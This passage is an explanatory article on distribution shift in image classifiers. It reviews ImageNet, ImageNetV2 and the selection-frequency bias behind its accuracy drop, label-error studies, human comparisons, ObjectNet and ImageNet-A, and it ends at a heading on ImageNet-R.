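# Did scale and diverse pretraining data fix distribution-shift failures in image models?

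## How image classifiers are trained and tested, and what the critics predicted

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "mug" or "teapot". During the 2010s, classifiers built from neural networks matched and then exceeded the measured accuracy of people on ImageNet, the field's main benchmark. But the same classifiers lost much of that accuracy on photographs from a slightly different source, and several critics argued that larger collections of training photographs would not fix this. From 2021, models trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images, beginning with OpenAI's CLIP, closed much of the gap on the standard tests. It is harder to determine what produced the improvement and how far it extends beyond those tests.

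### Training, testing and the source of the images

Suppose a retailer wants a program that sorts photographs of kitchenware into mugs, bowls and teapots. The staff take 30,000 pictures from the shop's catalogue and label each one correctly. The computer represents each picture as a grid of numbers that record the colour of each pixel. A neural network turns the grid into three scores, one per label, through many layers of arithmetic that depend on millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start out random, so the first scores are random too. In training, the computer runs a batch of labelled pictures through the network, measures how far the scores are from the correct labels, and works out which small change to each parameter would reduce the error. It makes those changes and goes on to the next batch, usually passing through the whole collection many times. Nobody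 specifies which features to use, such as a teapot's spout, so training can pick up any pattern of pixels that helps to separate the labels in the training pictures, even one that has nothing to do with the objects themselves.

A large enough network could do well on its training pictures by memorizing them, so the staff hold back some of the catalogue, say 3,000 pictures, and use these only for the test. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. The network's accuracy (in full, top-1 accuracy) is the share of held-out pictures for which its first answer is correct.

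If the retailer's staff drew the held-out set at random from the catalogue, accuracy on that set is a good estimate of accuracy on new pictures from the same source. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, put the margin of error for a test set of 10,000 images at no more than about one percentage point, with 95% confidence. But the calculation assumes a random draw from the same source, and a customer's phone picture of a chipped mug in a dark sink comes from a different one. The held-out score puts no limit on the error rate for pictures like that. Accuracy on them may be just as high or very low, and the retailer can find out only by testing them.

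Researchers call such a source, with its typical subjects, styles, cameras and labelling habits, a *distribution*. Test images from the same source as the training images are *in-distribution* (ID), while images from a different source, such as the phone pictures, are *out-of-distribution* (OOD). The difference between the two sources is a *distribution shift*. In practice, researchers often treat ImageNet's own test images as the ID reference even for a model trained on pictures from elsewhere. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) distinguish two kinds of shift by whether anyone has altered the images. The phone pictures are an example of a *natural shift* because they are unmodified photographs collected in a different way. If the staff blurred the catalogue pictures, or added artificial noise or fog, they would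 create a *synthetic shift*. Synthetic shifts are easy to create and can be controlled precisely, but a model that still classifies blurred pictures correctly may fail on the phone picture of the sink.

The retailer need not start from random parameters. *Pretraining* means first training a model on a large general collection, perhaps millions of pictures that have little to do with kitchenware. *Fine-tuning* means training that model further on the labelled catalogue. In *zero-shot classification*, the staff supply only the words "mug", "bowl" and "teapot", and the pretrained model picks the word that best fits each picture, without training on any images from the catalogue. This requires a model that relates pictures to words, which *language-image pretraining* provides by training on images and their web captions.

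### ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and a subset of it was used for an annual contest from 2010 to 2017. According to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, its makers entered the names of object categories into several image search engines, in English and in translation, then paid crowd workers to vote on whether each picture contained the object. The version in use since 2012 has 1,000 classes, 120 of them dog breeds, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers collected the validation and test images together and divided them at random. They kept the test labels secret, so most published accuracies refer to the validation images. A manual check of 1,500 test images found five labelling errors.

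The contest made deep learning the standard method in computer vision. Its usual measure was top-5 error, the share of images for which the correct label is missing from the model's five best guesses. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) lists winning errors of 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017. The 2012 winner was AlexNet, a network with 60 million parameters that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton presented in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Claims of "superhuman" vision date from 2015, when *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported an error of 4.94% against a human figure of 5.1%. The human figure came from one trained annotator and 1,500 images, and the paper cautioned that its result did not show that machine vision is better than human vision in general.

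After 2012, researchers also found that a network trained on ImageNet made a good starting point for other visual tasks, and ImageNet became the field's usual pretraining dataset. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, describe this as a shift from treating ImageNet as one task among others to treating it as a stand-in for the visual world. Researchers had questioned since before AlexNet how well any dataset could represent the visual world.

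### Torralba and Efros: one collection against another

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a classifier to detect cars on each of six labelled photograph collections, including ImageNet and SUN09, a collection of whole scenes. Each classifier learned from 500 pictures with cars and 2,000 without, and was then tested on pictures from all six collections. The score was average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the pictures with cars above the rest. Its maximum is 100, as with accuracy, but the two measures are different. The classifiers averaged 53.4 on test pictures from their own collection and 27.5 on pictures from the other five. The one trained on ImageNet scored 57.4 on ImageNet test pictures and 11.4 on SUN09.

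The mismatch between collections can explain the gap between the averages of 53.4 and 27.5, whereas differences in difficulty cannot, because each of the six test sets carries the same weight in both averages. Difficulty did vary considerably. When the target was people instead of cars, the ImageNet classifier scored higher on the other collections (33.9) than on its own (20.7), largely because two of the others were very easy. A more serious limitation is the age of the method. These classifiers relied on hand-designed image features and a few thousand training pictures, so the experiment does not show how a deep network trained on a million pictures would perform.

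Torralba and Efros offered several likely causes. Collectors favour certain scenes, and labellers disagree about the boundaries between categories. Photographers also tend to shoot objects in similar ways. In an image search for "mug", for example, almost all the mugs had the handle on the right. Finally, for a category such as cars, a collection contains only a small sample of everything that is *not* a car, so a classifier may never be trained on the things most easily confused with one.

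A program could tell the collections apart. Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to name which of twelve collections a picture came from, using 1,000 pictures from each. It was right 39% of the time, where guessing would give 8%. Thirteen years later, Liu and He repeated the test with a modern network and three much larger and more varied web collections. The network named the right collection for 84.7% of new pictures, against 33.3% for guessing. When they randomly divided a single collection into made-up datasets, the network found no general pattern to use, so the high score reflects real differences that remained despite the collections' size and variety. Those differences need not lower accuracy at recognising objects, though, because they may not matter for telling a mug from a bowl.

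### Five predictions

Two critiques from 2018 carry most of the case against deep learning that bears on image classifiers. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, set out ten concerns about the whole approach, language and game-playing included. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist who had been making related arguments about neural networks since the 1990s. Yuille and Liu (2018), in *Deep Nets*, wrote as computer vision researchers who used the methods every day, and argued that possible scenes are too numerous for any dataset to cover. From these two works one can draw five predictions definite enough to check:

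1. Accuracy will drop on any newly collected test set.
2. Familiar objects in new styles, views or settings will defeat models trained on any practical dataset.
3. More data will not suffice, and different methods will be needed.
4. Models will lean on accidental cues and fail when these mislead.
5. An average score on a finite test set cannot vouch for rare cases.

Some of these are blunter than what the critics wrote, and the differences matter for the scoring.

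Marcus wrote that deep learning systems do less well when the test set "differs importantly" from the training set, and Yuille and Liu wrote that networks with good benchmark results "may fail badly" on images from outside the dataset. These critics did not predict a drop on every new test set. A new test set made by the original procedure does not obviously differ importantly from the old one, and Recht and colleagues wrote that one would at least hope for good performance on it. A large drop on such a set would therefore be a worse result for the classifiers than the critics had strictly predicted.

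The strongest warning about new views of familiar objects came from Hinton, one of AlexNet's creators, and two co-authors. In a passage Marcus quotes, they said that convolutional networks (the dominant type in vision at the time) had difficulty with novel viewpoints, and that fixing this would require exponential growth in either the network or the labelled training set. Yuille and Liu reported that a sofa detector's score ranged from 0.1 to 1.0, the maximum, as the camera moved around a computer-generated room. They also expected new settings to cause problems. In these two works, neither Marcus nor Yuille and Liu predicted failure on new artistic styles, such as a sketch or a painting of a mug.

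The claim that more data will not be enough has a longer history, and Marcus's version rests on an experiment from 1997. He trained small networks to return whatever binary number they were given, using only even numbers as examples. The networks handled new even numbers but failed on every odd one, returning 14 for 15, for example. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so nothing in the training data tied the last digit of the output to the last digit of the input. Marcus concluded that networks interpolate within a "training space", the region around their examples, and do not extrapolate beyond it. In 2018 he saw no general solution to this problem within deep learning, and it was his main reason for wanting other kinds of methods.

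It is less clear that this was a forecast about image classification. Marcus was writing about general intelligence, and he granted that deep learning is a valuable tool for perceptual classification where vast amounts of data are available. He also acknowledged that adding altered copies of training images can broaden the range of training examples, and that this is more useful in vision than in language. Yuille and Liu did make a forecast about vision. They argued that big datasets would not be big enough for complex real-world visual tasks, and that new methods would be required. Some researchers who were not critics expected this too. Taori and colleagues, who built benchmarks, had found that larger training sets helped more than any other available remedy, but in 2020 they still thought new algorithmic ideas would probably be necessary.

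Two ambiguities make it hard to judge the prediction against the later evidence. First, if a larger collection includes phone pictures of mugs in sinks, those pictures are now inside the training space. Success on them doesn't contradict Marcus's principle, but it does weaken the forecast that no practical collection could be large enough. Second, CLIP changed both the training method and the data, so its results alone cannot show that changing the data was sufficient.

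Torralba and Efros had already worried about accidental cues. They observed that boats nearly always appear on water, so a "lazy classifier" may detect the water instead. In the retailer's case, a photographer who stood every teapot on a wooden tray would have supplied a *spurious feature*, a cue that goes with the label in the training data without defining it. The held-out pictures have the same trays, so the test would not expose the fault. Marcus made the point only in general terms, as a failure to distinguish correlation from causation, but Yuille and Liu applied it to pictures. In an example from Yuille's group, pasting a guitar into a photograph of a monkey in the jungle led a network to label the monkey a person and the guitar a bird. Yuille and Liu traced the error to datasets that show each object in too few settings. If that is the cause, more varied data should help at least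 somewhat, which makes this prediction easier to disprove with scale than the general claim that networks learn correlations.

The prediction about rare cases rests partly on arithmetic. If a kind of picture turns up once in 10,000, a random test set of 50,000 images will contain about five of them, and a model that gets all five wrong loses only a hundredth of a percentage point. Yuille and Liu's example was a baby sitting in the road, which the datasets behind self-driving cars almost never include. They wanted tests that look for the worst case instead of the average. Marcus made the engineering argument that it is hard to guarantee a system will work on novel data unlike its training data. However much models improve, a high average can't prove that they handle rare images. Evidence can show whether models with excellent averages still fail on unusual images, and how badly.

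## Rebuilding the ImageNet test set: why accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points

For most of the 2010s, researchers compared their classifiers on the same 50,000 ImageNet validation images, repeatedly adjusting their networks and checking the scores. This can make a test less reliable, because the winning designs may suit those particular photographs and not photographs in general. Recht and colleagues checked for this by building new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark that researchers had used even more heavily. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Every classifier they tried scored lower on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

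### Copying the original procedure

CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Its makers took them from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures that search engines had returned for about 75,000 keywords. Recht and colleagues traced each CIFAR-10 picture back to its keyword so that they could match the mix of pictures within each class. The most common keyword among the airplanes is "stealth bomber", for example, so a test set full of airliners would not be comparable. One team member then took the role of the students who had originally picked the pictures, and another took the role of the researchers who had checked them. They ran no classifier until they had finished. The new test set, CIFAR-10.1, has 2,000 new pictures in nearly the same keyword proportions as CIFAR-10.

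For ImageNet, the researchers went back to the photo-sharing site Flickr and took only pictures uploaded in roughly the same period as the originals. Like ImageNet's makers, they hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and gave them the original task. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures with the name and definition of one class, and selected every picture that contained the object. At least ten workers judged each picture. Every grid included some old validation images to show how the same workers judged the old set. The researchers then checked the chosen pictures and removed any with wrong labels. The new set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 pictures, ten for each of the 1,000 classes.

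### Three possible causes

The accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 contest winner, fell from 56.5% on the old images to 44.0% on the new ones. ResNet-152, a widely used network, fell from 78.3% to 67.0%, and PNASNet, the best model in the comparison, fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. On the more lenient top-5 measure, the best model fell from 96% to 90%, close to the 89% that the best model scored in the 2013 contest. Recht and colleagues estimated that this drop equals about five years of progress.

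They split the drop into three parts. Written in terms of accuracy, the split is:

old score − new score = (old score − accuracy on the old source) + (accuracy on the old source − accuracy on the new source) + (accuracy on the new source − new score)

The first bracket is the *adaptivity gap*, the amount by which years of tuning on the old images have inflated the old score. The second is the *distribution gap*, the difference in difficulty between the two sources of images. The third is the *generalization gap*, the effect of chance in picking the 10,000 new images. Suppose a model scores 76% on the old set and 64.2% on the new one. If it would get 74% on unlimited pictures from the old source and 65% on unlimited pictures from the new one, the three gaps are 2, 9 and 0.8 points. Nobody can observe the 74% and 65% figures, so a single model's scores cannot show which gap caused the drop.

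Luck is easy to dismiss. With 10,000 images, chance moves a score by no more than about two points even at 99.99% confidence. To separate the other two causes, Recht and colleagues compared more than 60 models from different years. Later models came out of more rounds of tuning on the old images, so if tuning had inflated the scores, it should have inflated theirs the most. Each extra point on the old test would then be worth less than a point on the new one. The fitted line shows the opposite:

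new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

For a model at 76%, this gives 84.4 − 20.2 = 64.2%, a drop of 11.8 points. A model at 77% should reach 65.3%, so each additional point on the old test corresponds to 1.11 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding gain is 1.69 points. The ranking hardly changed. AlexNet came 64th on both ImageNet sets and ResNet-152 came 21st on both, while PNASNet slipped from first to third. If some models had ranked well because of quirks in the old images, they should have fallen in the ranking on the new ones.

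This evidence rules out overfitting that grows with each generation of models, but not overfitting that inflates every model's score by the same amount. If tuning had inflated every model's accuracy on the original test set by three points, the slope and the ranking would be the same. Recht and colleagues acknowledged this and noted that testing for it would probably require images from the original collection that someone had kept hidden for years.

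They also tested several mundane explanations on CIFAR-10, where training takes little compute. About 8% of the old test pictures were near-copies of training pictures, but this accounted for only 0.6 points of a typical model's 93% score on the old test. New training settings raised one network's score on the new pictures from 85.3% to 85.8%. Adding about half of the new pictures to the same network's training data barely helped. Finally, they trained networks to tell old test pictures from new ones, and the best was right 53.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Programs had easily told apart the collections in Torralba and Efros's experiment, so the new test set was a very good copy by that standard. But the networks trained on only 3,200 pictures and could have missed a subtle difference.

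### Selection frequency

Recht and colleagues found that ImageNet scores changed a great deal with the pictures' *selection frequency*, the share of workers who select a picture when asked for its class. If nine of ten workers select a picture as a teapot, its selection frequency is 0.9. They built three versions of the new test set from the same Flickr candidates, each using selection frequency differently. MatchedFrequency, the version used for all the ImageNet figures above, matches the distribution of selection frequencies that they measured among the old images of each class. Threshold0.7 contains pictures that at least 70% of workers selected. TopImages contains the ten pictures in each class with the highest selection frequencies.

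| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Old validation images | 0.71 | – |
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The choice of rule moves the average score by about 14 points, as much as the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and a few models built to match it. Accuracy rose on TopImages, which refutes the most sweeping prediction drawn from the critics, that accuracy will drop on *any* newly collected test set.

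But MatchedFrequency produced by far the largest drop in the table, even though it has a slightly higher selection frequency than the old images and so should be no harder by this measure.

### What goes wrong when the measurement is noisy

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to how the new pictures were matched to the original ones. Ten workers' votes give only a rough estimate of the share of all workers who would accept a picture. The researchers compare the problem to matching fair coins with trick coins that always land heads. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that land heads every time, those coins will have the same record as the trick coins. On the next ten flips, however, they will land heads only about half the time.

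The same thing happens with pictures. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of all workers would accept a clear picture and 60% would accept a doubtful one. Of 1,000 ImageNet images, 900 are clear, because ImageNet's makers have already filtered them. Of 1,000 raw Flickr candidates, only 300 are clear. Ten workers judge each picture, and the replicators match the pictures that got exactly eight votes. A clear picture gets eight votes 19.4% of the time and a doubtful one 12.1% of the time, so the ImageNet group has 174 clear pictures and 12 doubtful ones, while the Flickr group has 58 clear and 85 doubtful. Both groups have a measured selection frequency of 80%. If all workers voted, the average selection frequency would be 88% for the ImageNet group and 72% for the Flickr group.

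Engstrom and colleagues also made a simple model of the procedure. When *n* workers judge each picture, a share *n*/(*n* + α + β) of the new set has the intended mix of true selection frequencies, and the rest has the mix of the unfiltered Flickr pool. Here α and β describe the shape of the pool's mix. If both are 2, ten workers give a share of 10/14, which leaves about 29% of the new set with the unfiltered mix. Forty workers would reduce this to 9%, and no finite number of workers would eliminate it.

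The bias also appeared in new measurements. Engstrom and colleagues had forty workers judge each ImageNetV2 image and a sample of the old ones. The old images averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%, respectively. Both averages rose, probably because Engstrom's team screened its workers and put more good pictures in each grid, but the order also reversed. The workers did not know which set a picture came from. In Recht's data, using five workers per picture instead of ten widened the accuracy gap from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise was the cause.

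Engstrom and colleagues reweighted the new images so that their selection frequencies matched those of the old set, then recalculated each model's accuracy. With the uncorrected forty-worker readings, the average drop shrank from 11.7 points to 5.7. Those readings are slightly noisy, which left some bias. A standard correction that estimates the bias by leaving out one worker at a time reduced the drop to 4.6 points, and a fitted model of the true selection frequencies reduced it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. By this last estimate, about 8.1 of the 11.7 points are associated with the new images' lower selection frequency.

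The correction also weakens the argument from the slope, which falls from 1.13 by their calculation to 1.01 ± 0.09. Each extra point on the old test now corresponds to about one extra point on the new test, and the margin of error allows for slightly less. This is still not the pattern expected if researchers had spent years tuning models to the old test's quirks, but the more than one-for-one gain that Recht and colleagues had pointed to may not be real.

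Some of the remaining 3.6 points may also be bias. The correction ignores differences in how readily workers accept images, and some workers accept almost anything. Also, both the original and the recent workers approved the old images, while only the recent workers approved the new ones.

### The same images in front of people

The reweighting only estimates how models would score if the new set had fewer doubtful pictures. It doesn't show that the drop was mostly an illusion, because the models did get the doubtful pictures wrong. Whether those errors count against the models depends on whether a person would get the same pictures right.

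Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested this directly in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Five of the paper's authors studied the 1,000 classes using practice tasks and a labelling guide of about 400 pages. They then labelled 1,000 old and 1,000 new images in shuffled order, taking a median of 26 seconds per image, and could consult 100 training pictures per class. Many images show more than one thing, such as a desk with a laptop and a mug on it, so an answer counted as correct if it matched any valid label. Three of the authors had reviewed the predictions of 72 models to establish which labels were valid, and all five labellers reviewed the human answers afterwards without seeing which were their own.

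| | Old images (%) | New images (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 8.4 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.3 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 5.9 |
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 0.8 |
| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 0.8 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | −0.5 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 0.9 |
| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 0.7 |

(The drops come from unrounded scores.)

All 72 models lost between 5 and 8 points of accuracy on the new images, while none of the five people lost as much as one. FixRes, the best model, beat two of the people on the old images but none on the new ones. The 2015 claims of superhuman vision look even weaker, because the five people scored 3 to 9 points above the models of that time. People also made different kinds of mistakes. Of the ten images that all five got wrong, nine showed dogs and one showed a monkey. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, Person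 C, one of the five, scored 99.1% on the old images and 99.8% on the new ones, while FixRes fell from 95.0% to 89.1%.

Prior exposure may have helped persons A, B and C, who had seen the test images and their labels while reviewing the models' predictions and relied on a six-month break to forget them. But D and E had not seen them, and they did about as well. With 1,000 images per set, each score has a margin of error of one to two points, so the study could have missed a small human drop. The five participants were also heavily trained researchers, so their results may not apply to typical viewers.

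Labelling times suggest that the new images are slightly harder for people. The median time was a minute or less for 756 of the old images and 714 of the new ones. On these quickly labelled images, FixRes's accuracy fell by 3.9 points from the old set to the new one, compared with 5.9 on all images, and ResNet-50's fell by 7.2, compared with 8.4. This fits the finding of Engstrom and colleagues that the new set has more doubtful images. But doubtful images can't explain the whole drop, because the models still lost several points on images that people labelled quickly and almost perfectly.

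### Wrong labels, and images with several right ones

A model also loses points when it is right and the label is wrong. Recent checks have found far more wrong labels than the five in 1,500 that ImageNet's makers reported. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators rechecked all 50,000 validation images. They judged about 12% of the labels wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Another 33.3% of the images show objects from more than one class. Some errors are obvious, such as a suspension bridge labelled as a pier, but others take an expert to notice. The annotators traced one photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a biologist in Utah and found that it showed a sidewinder, a nearly identical American snake.

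Errors like these lower scores on both test sets, so they can explain the drop only if the new set has more of them. Volkov and colleagues think it does. They took the images on which two strong recent models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2, gave the same answer. That shared answer contradicted the corrected labels on 4.7% of the old images and the published labels on 11.2% of the ImageNetV2 images. From the difference, they estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 new images have wrong labels. This estimate assumes that the two models are equally reliable on both sets, which is the point in dispute. The comparison is also uneven because the corrected labels for the old images allow several right answers, while the published labels for the new ones allow only one.

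In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) made the strongest claim of this kind, concluding that the drop is largely a product of the scoring. They tested 315 models and found the usual drops, of 6 to 14 points. When they accepted any valid label, the drops shrank to between 0 and 11 points, and 78 models lost less than one point. In their data, about 48% of the new images have several valid labels, compared with 16% of the old ones.

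That contrast is probably too large, because the labels for the two sets came from different relabelling projects. The number of valid labels found for an image depends on how hard the annotators look, and estimates of the share of old images with several valid labels range from 11% to 33%. Shankar and colleagues, who used one procedure for both sets, found 30.0% for the old images and 34.4% for the new. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) reports that, in an earlier relabelling, ordinary accuracy was about 10 points lower on images with several valid labels. At that rate, the extra 4.4 percentage points of such images in the new set would lower a model's overall accuracy by roughly half a point at most, and even an extra 32 percentage points would lower it by only about three. Relabelling one set more generously can also inflate scores on that set, because more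 answers count as correct. The 5 to 8 points that Shankar and colleagues found under a common procedure are the better estimate of the drop that remains.

Label errors matter more when deciding which images are "hard". Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found that 61% of the original ImageNet images that all 66 tested classifiers got wrong were mislabelled, and only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object. On ImageNetV2, 67% of the images that every classifier got wrong were mislabelled. Most images in such a set are therefore labelling mistakes, so the set provides little evidence of weaknesses in the classifiers.

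The relabelling work also suggests a kind of overfitting that ImageNetV2 could not have detected. In a talk titled *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Kolesnikov reported that the recent gains of ImageNet classifiers were much smaller on newly collected labels than on the original ones. If models had learned the biases of ImageNet's labelling procedure, this would also raise their scores on a new test set made by the same procedure. The results of Volkov and colleagues are consistent with this explanation, since their corrected labels raised GPT-5.4's score by 5.1 points but raised the score of EVA-02, a model trained on ImageNet's own labels, by only 0.05.

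### How much brittleness is left

Recht and colleagues concluded that classifiers fail to generalize reliably even in a "benign environment". The weakest part of that conclusion now is the assumption that the new images came from virtually the same source as the old. The new images were somewhat harder because of an unnoticed flaw in the matching. For images of truly equal selection frequency, the best estimate of the drop is 3.6 points, and further corrections might reduce it. Subtracting the effect of bad labels from this figure as well would double-count part of the correction, because images with questionable labels tend to have low selection frequencies. Neither Engstrom and colleagues nor Shankar and colleagues applied both corrections.

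The finding that models lost 5 to 8 points on the new images, while trained people lost almost none, has held up. CIFAR-10.1 offers some independent support because it was built without matching selection frequencies, so the bias that Engstrom and colleagues found cannot have arisen there. Typical networks lost about 8 points on it, and the best fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, nearly tripling its error rate. Nine graduate students labelled the pictures that were hardest for models and scored 0.8 points higher on average on the new ones than on the old, but this is weak evidence because there were only 115 new pictures.

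Judged by human performance, the new images did not differ importantly from the old ones, so the classifiers still did worse than a strict reading of Marcus's prediction implied. More data had not helped by 2020, at least not in the form then available. FixRes, which was pretrained on a billion Instagram pictures and then trained on ImageNet, lost 5.9 points of accuracy, while AdvProp, which did not use those pictures, lost 5.3.

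## ObjectNet and other hard test sets: what 204 ImageNet models showed in 2020

ImageNetV2 was designed to match ImageNet as closely as possible. In 2019 and 2020, researchers built other test sets that deliberately differ from ImageNet. They changed the kind of picture but kept ImageNet's class names, so that any ImageNet classifier could be tested without further training. Scores fell much further on these sets than on ImageNetV2. ResNet-152, which gets 78% on the ImageNet validation images and 67% on ImageNetV2, got 29% on household objects in odd positions and 6% on photographs chosen because a smaller network of the same family had misclassified them.

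Newer models did better on these tests, but they also did better on ImageNet, so their higher scores may have reflected only a general improvement in classifiers. Taori and colleagues compared 204 models to try to separate this general improvement from gains in robustness to distribution shift.

### ObjectNet: household objects in odd positions

People who post photographs online tend to choose typical views in typical places. To avoid this bias, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, paid workers on Mechanical Turk to photograph objects in their own homes. For each picture, the software chose at random one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations, so a teapot is about as likely to appear upside down in a bedroom as upright in a kitchen. The worker read the object's name, without seeing an example that might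 suggest a particular kind of chair or teapot, and turned the object to match an animated box on the phone's screen.

Nearly 6,000 workers took 95,824 pictures. The team threw out about half, including many photographs of screens taken by workers who did not have the object, and kept 50,000 pictures in 313 classes, 113 of which match ImageNet classes. The licence forbids training models on the pictures, and each one has a thin red border that helps researchers find copies in other collections.

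The team tested six ImageNet models, from AlexNet to PNASNet. On the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, all six scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet pictures than on ImageNet pictures. The newer models did better on both sets, but there was no sign that the gap was narrowing. In a preliminary test, seven people named the objects in ObjectNet pictures correctly about 95% of the time.

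Barbu and colleagues blamed the drop on the rooms, camera angles and rotations, but their figure for rooms is hardly evidence of this. For each class, they ranked the four rooms by ResNet-152's accuracy. On average, accuracy was 15 points higher in a class's best room than in its worst. The gap was also 15 points for camera angles, and 20 for rotations. Ranking the rooms this way produces a gap even if the room makes no difference, because accuracy varies by chance. Each class has about 160 pictures, or about 40 per room. If ResNet-152's true accuracy were 29% in every room, chance alone would produce an average gap of nearly 15 points. For the three camera angles, chance would produce a gap of about 10 points, so some of the effect of camera angle is probably real.

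The team also made a one-time exception to its own licence and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the pictures. Eight pictures per class raised accuracy on the shared classes from 29% to 39%, and 64 per class raised it to 50%. On eleven other datasets, eight pictures per class had typically added about 37 points. Barbu and colleagues concluded that the pictures are hard because they show objects in varied positions and settings, not because of some quirk of the collection that a network could quickly learn. That is plausible, but retraining the last layer only lets a network recombine the features it already has, so the experiment is weak evidence about what training a whole network on varied pictures would achieve. The team expected the benefits of more data to level off and thought that larger changes to network design might bring the next big improvement.

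Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that the comparison was unfair. ImageNet pictures often show one object close up, while many ObjectNet pictures show several objects, only one of which counts as the right answer. He drew a box around the named object in all 18,574 pictures from the shared classes and gave six networks only the contents of the box. Accuracy rose by 20 to 30 points, and for bananas it rose from 27% to 70%. He also found some wrong labels, objects that people could hardly recognise, and classes that are hard to tell apart, such as "full sized towel" and "hand towel".

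It is less clear how much of the drop this removes. Borji's scores on the whole pictures were lower than the published ones, and without the original code he could not find out why. Measured against the published scores, the boxes recovered only 10 to 15 points. Even if the full 30 points carried over, a gap of at least 15 would remain, and Borji concluded that the networks "suffer drastically" on ObjectNet. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) later suggested that the drop might come just from training on pictures of single objects, but Borji's boxes had already removed most of the clutter without closing the gap. The correction is also generous, because the boxes mark where the object is, while the ImageNet scores in the comparison came from pictures without boxes. On the other hand, the human figure of 95% overstates people's advantage, because they answered an easier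 question (which objects are in this scene?) than a network that gets one guess. The fair gap is probably well below 45 points and above 15.

### ImageNet-A: pictures that one network got wrong

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built the test set in *Natural Adversarial Examples* from photographs that classifiers got wrong. They downloaded photographs for 200 ImageNet classes from iNaturalist, Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo, and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each. They deleted a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often the same confusion could appear, such as a Persian cat taken for a lynx, and picked clear pictures by hand. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs. Filtering with the networks left 8,925, limiting repeated confusions left 1,452, and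 the researchers chose 80 of those.

The finished set, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 pictures. The researchers estimated human accuracy at about 90%. Ordinary classifiers also reach 90% or more on the usual ImageNet pictures of these classes, but on ImageNet-A, AlexNet got 1.8%, a newly trained ResNet-50 2.2% and ResNet-152 6.1%. Pretraining on about 14 million labelled pictures, some ten times as many as in ImageNet, raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 11.4%. Some design changes helped more. Res2Net-152, a modified ResNet-152, reached 22.4%.

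These scores do not measure how often a classifier fails on dragonflies, because the researchers kept only one in a thousand of the dragonfly photographs they downloaded, and chose those that ResNet-50 had got wrong. The selection also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three networks each get 800 of 1,000 pictures right, and a researcher keeps only the 200 that network A got wrong. Network B resembles A and repeats 160 of its mistakes. Network C works differently and its mistakes are unrelated to A's, so it gets only 40 of the 200 wrong. On the filtered set, A scores 0%, B scores 20% and C scores 80%, although all three were equally good on the full collection. A score on a filtered set therefore partly measures how closely a model resembles the one used for filtering.

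Filtering also exaggerates progress. If an improved version of A corrects ten of its 200 mistakes and makes no new ones, it gains one point on the full collection and five on the filtered set. Taori and colleagues found this pattern when they plotted ImageNet-A scores against ImageNet scores. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to 0.5%, the rate for guessing among 200 classes. Among stronger models, each additional point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. They pointed to a similar case in language research. The Swag test of everyday inference had been filtered against existing models, and when it came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later a new model, BERT, scored 86%.

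Resemblance to ResNet-50 cannot be the whole explanation, though. AlexNet is an older and quite different design, and it would have scored far above 1.8% if its mistakes had been unrelated to ResNet-50's. The pictures are hard for a wide range of networks, but less hard for better ones than the first scores suggested.

### ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch: drawings, toys and sculptures

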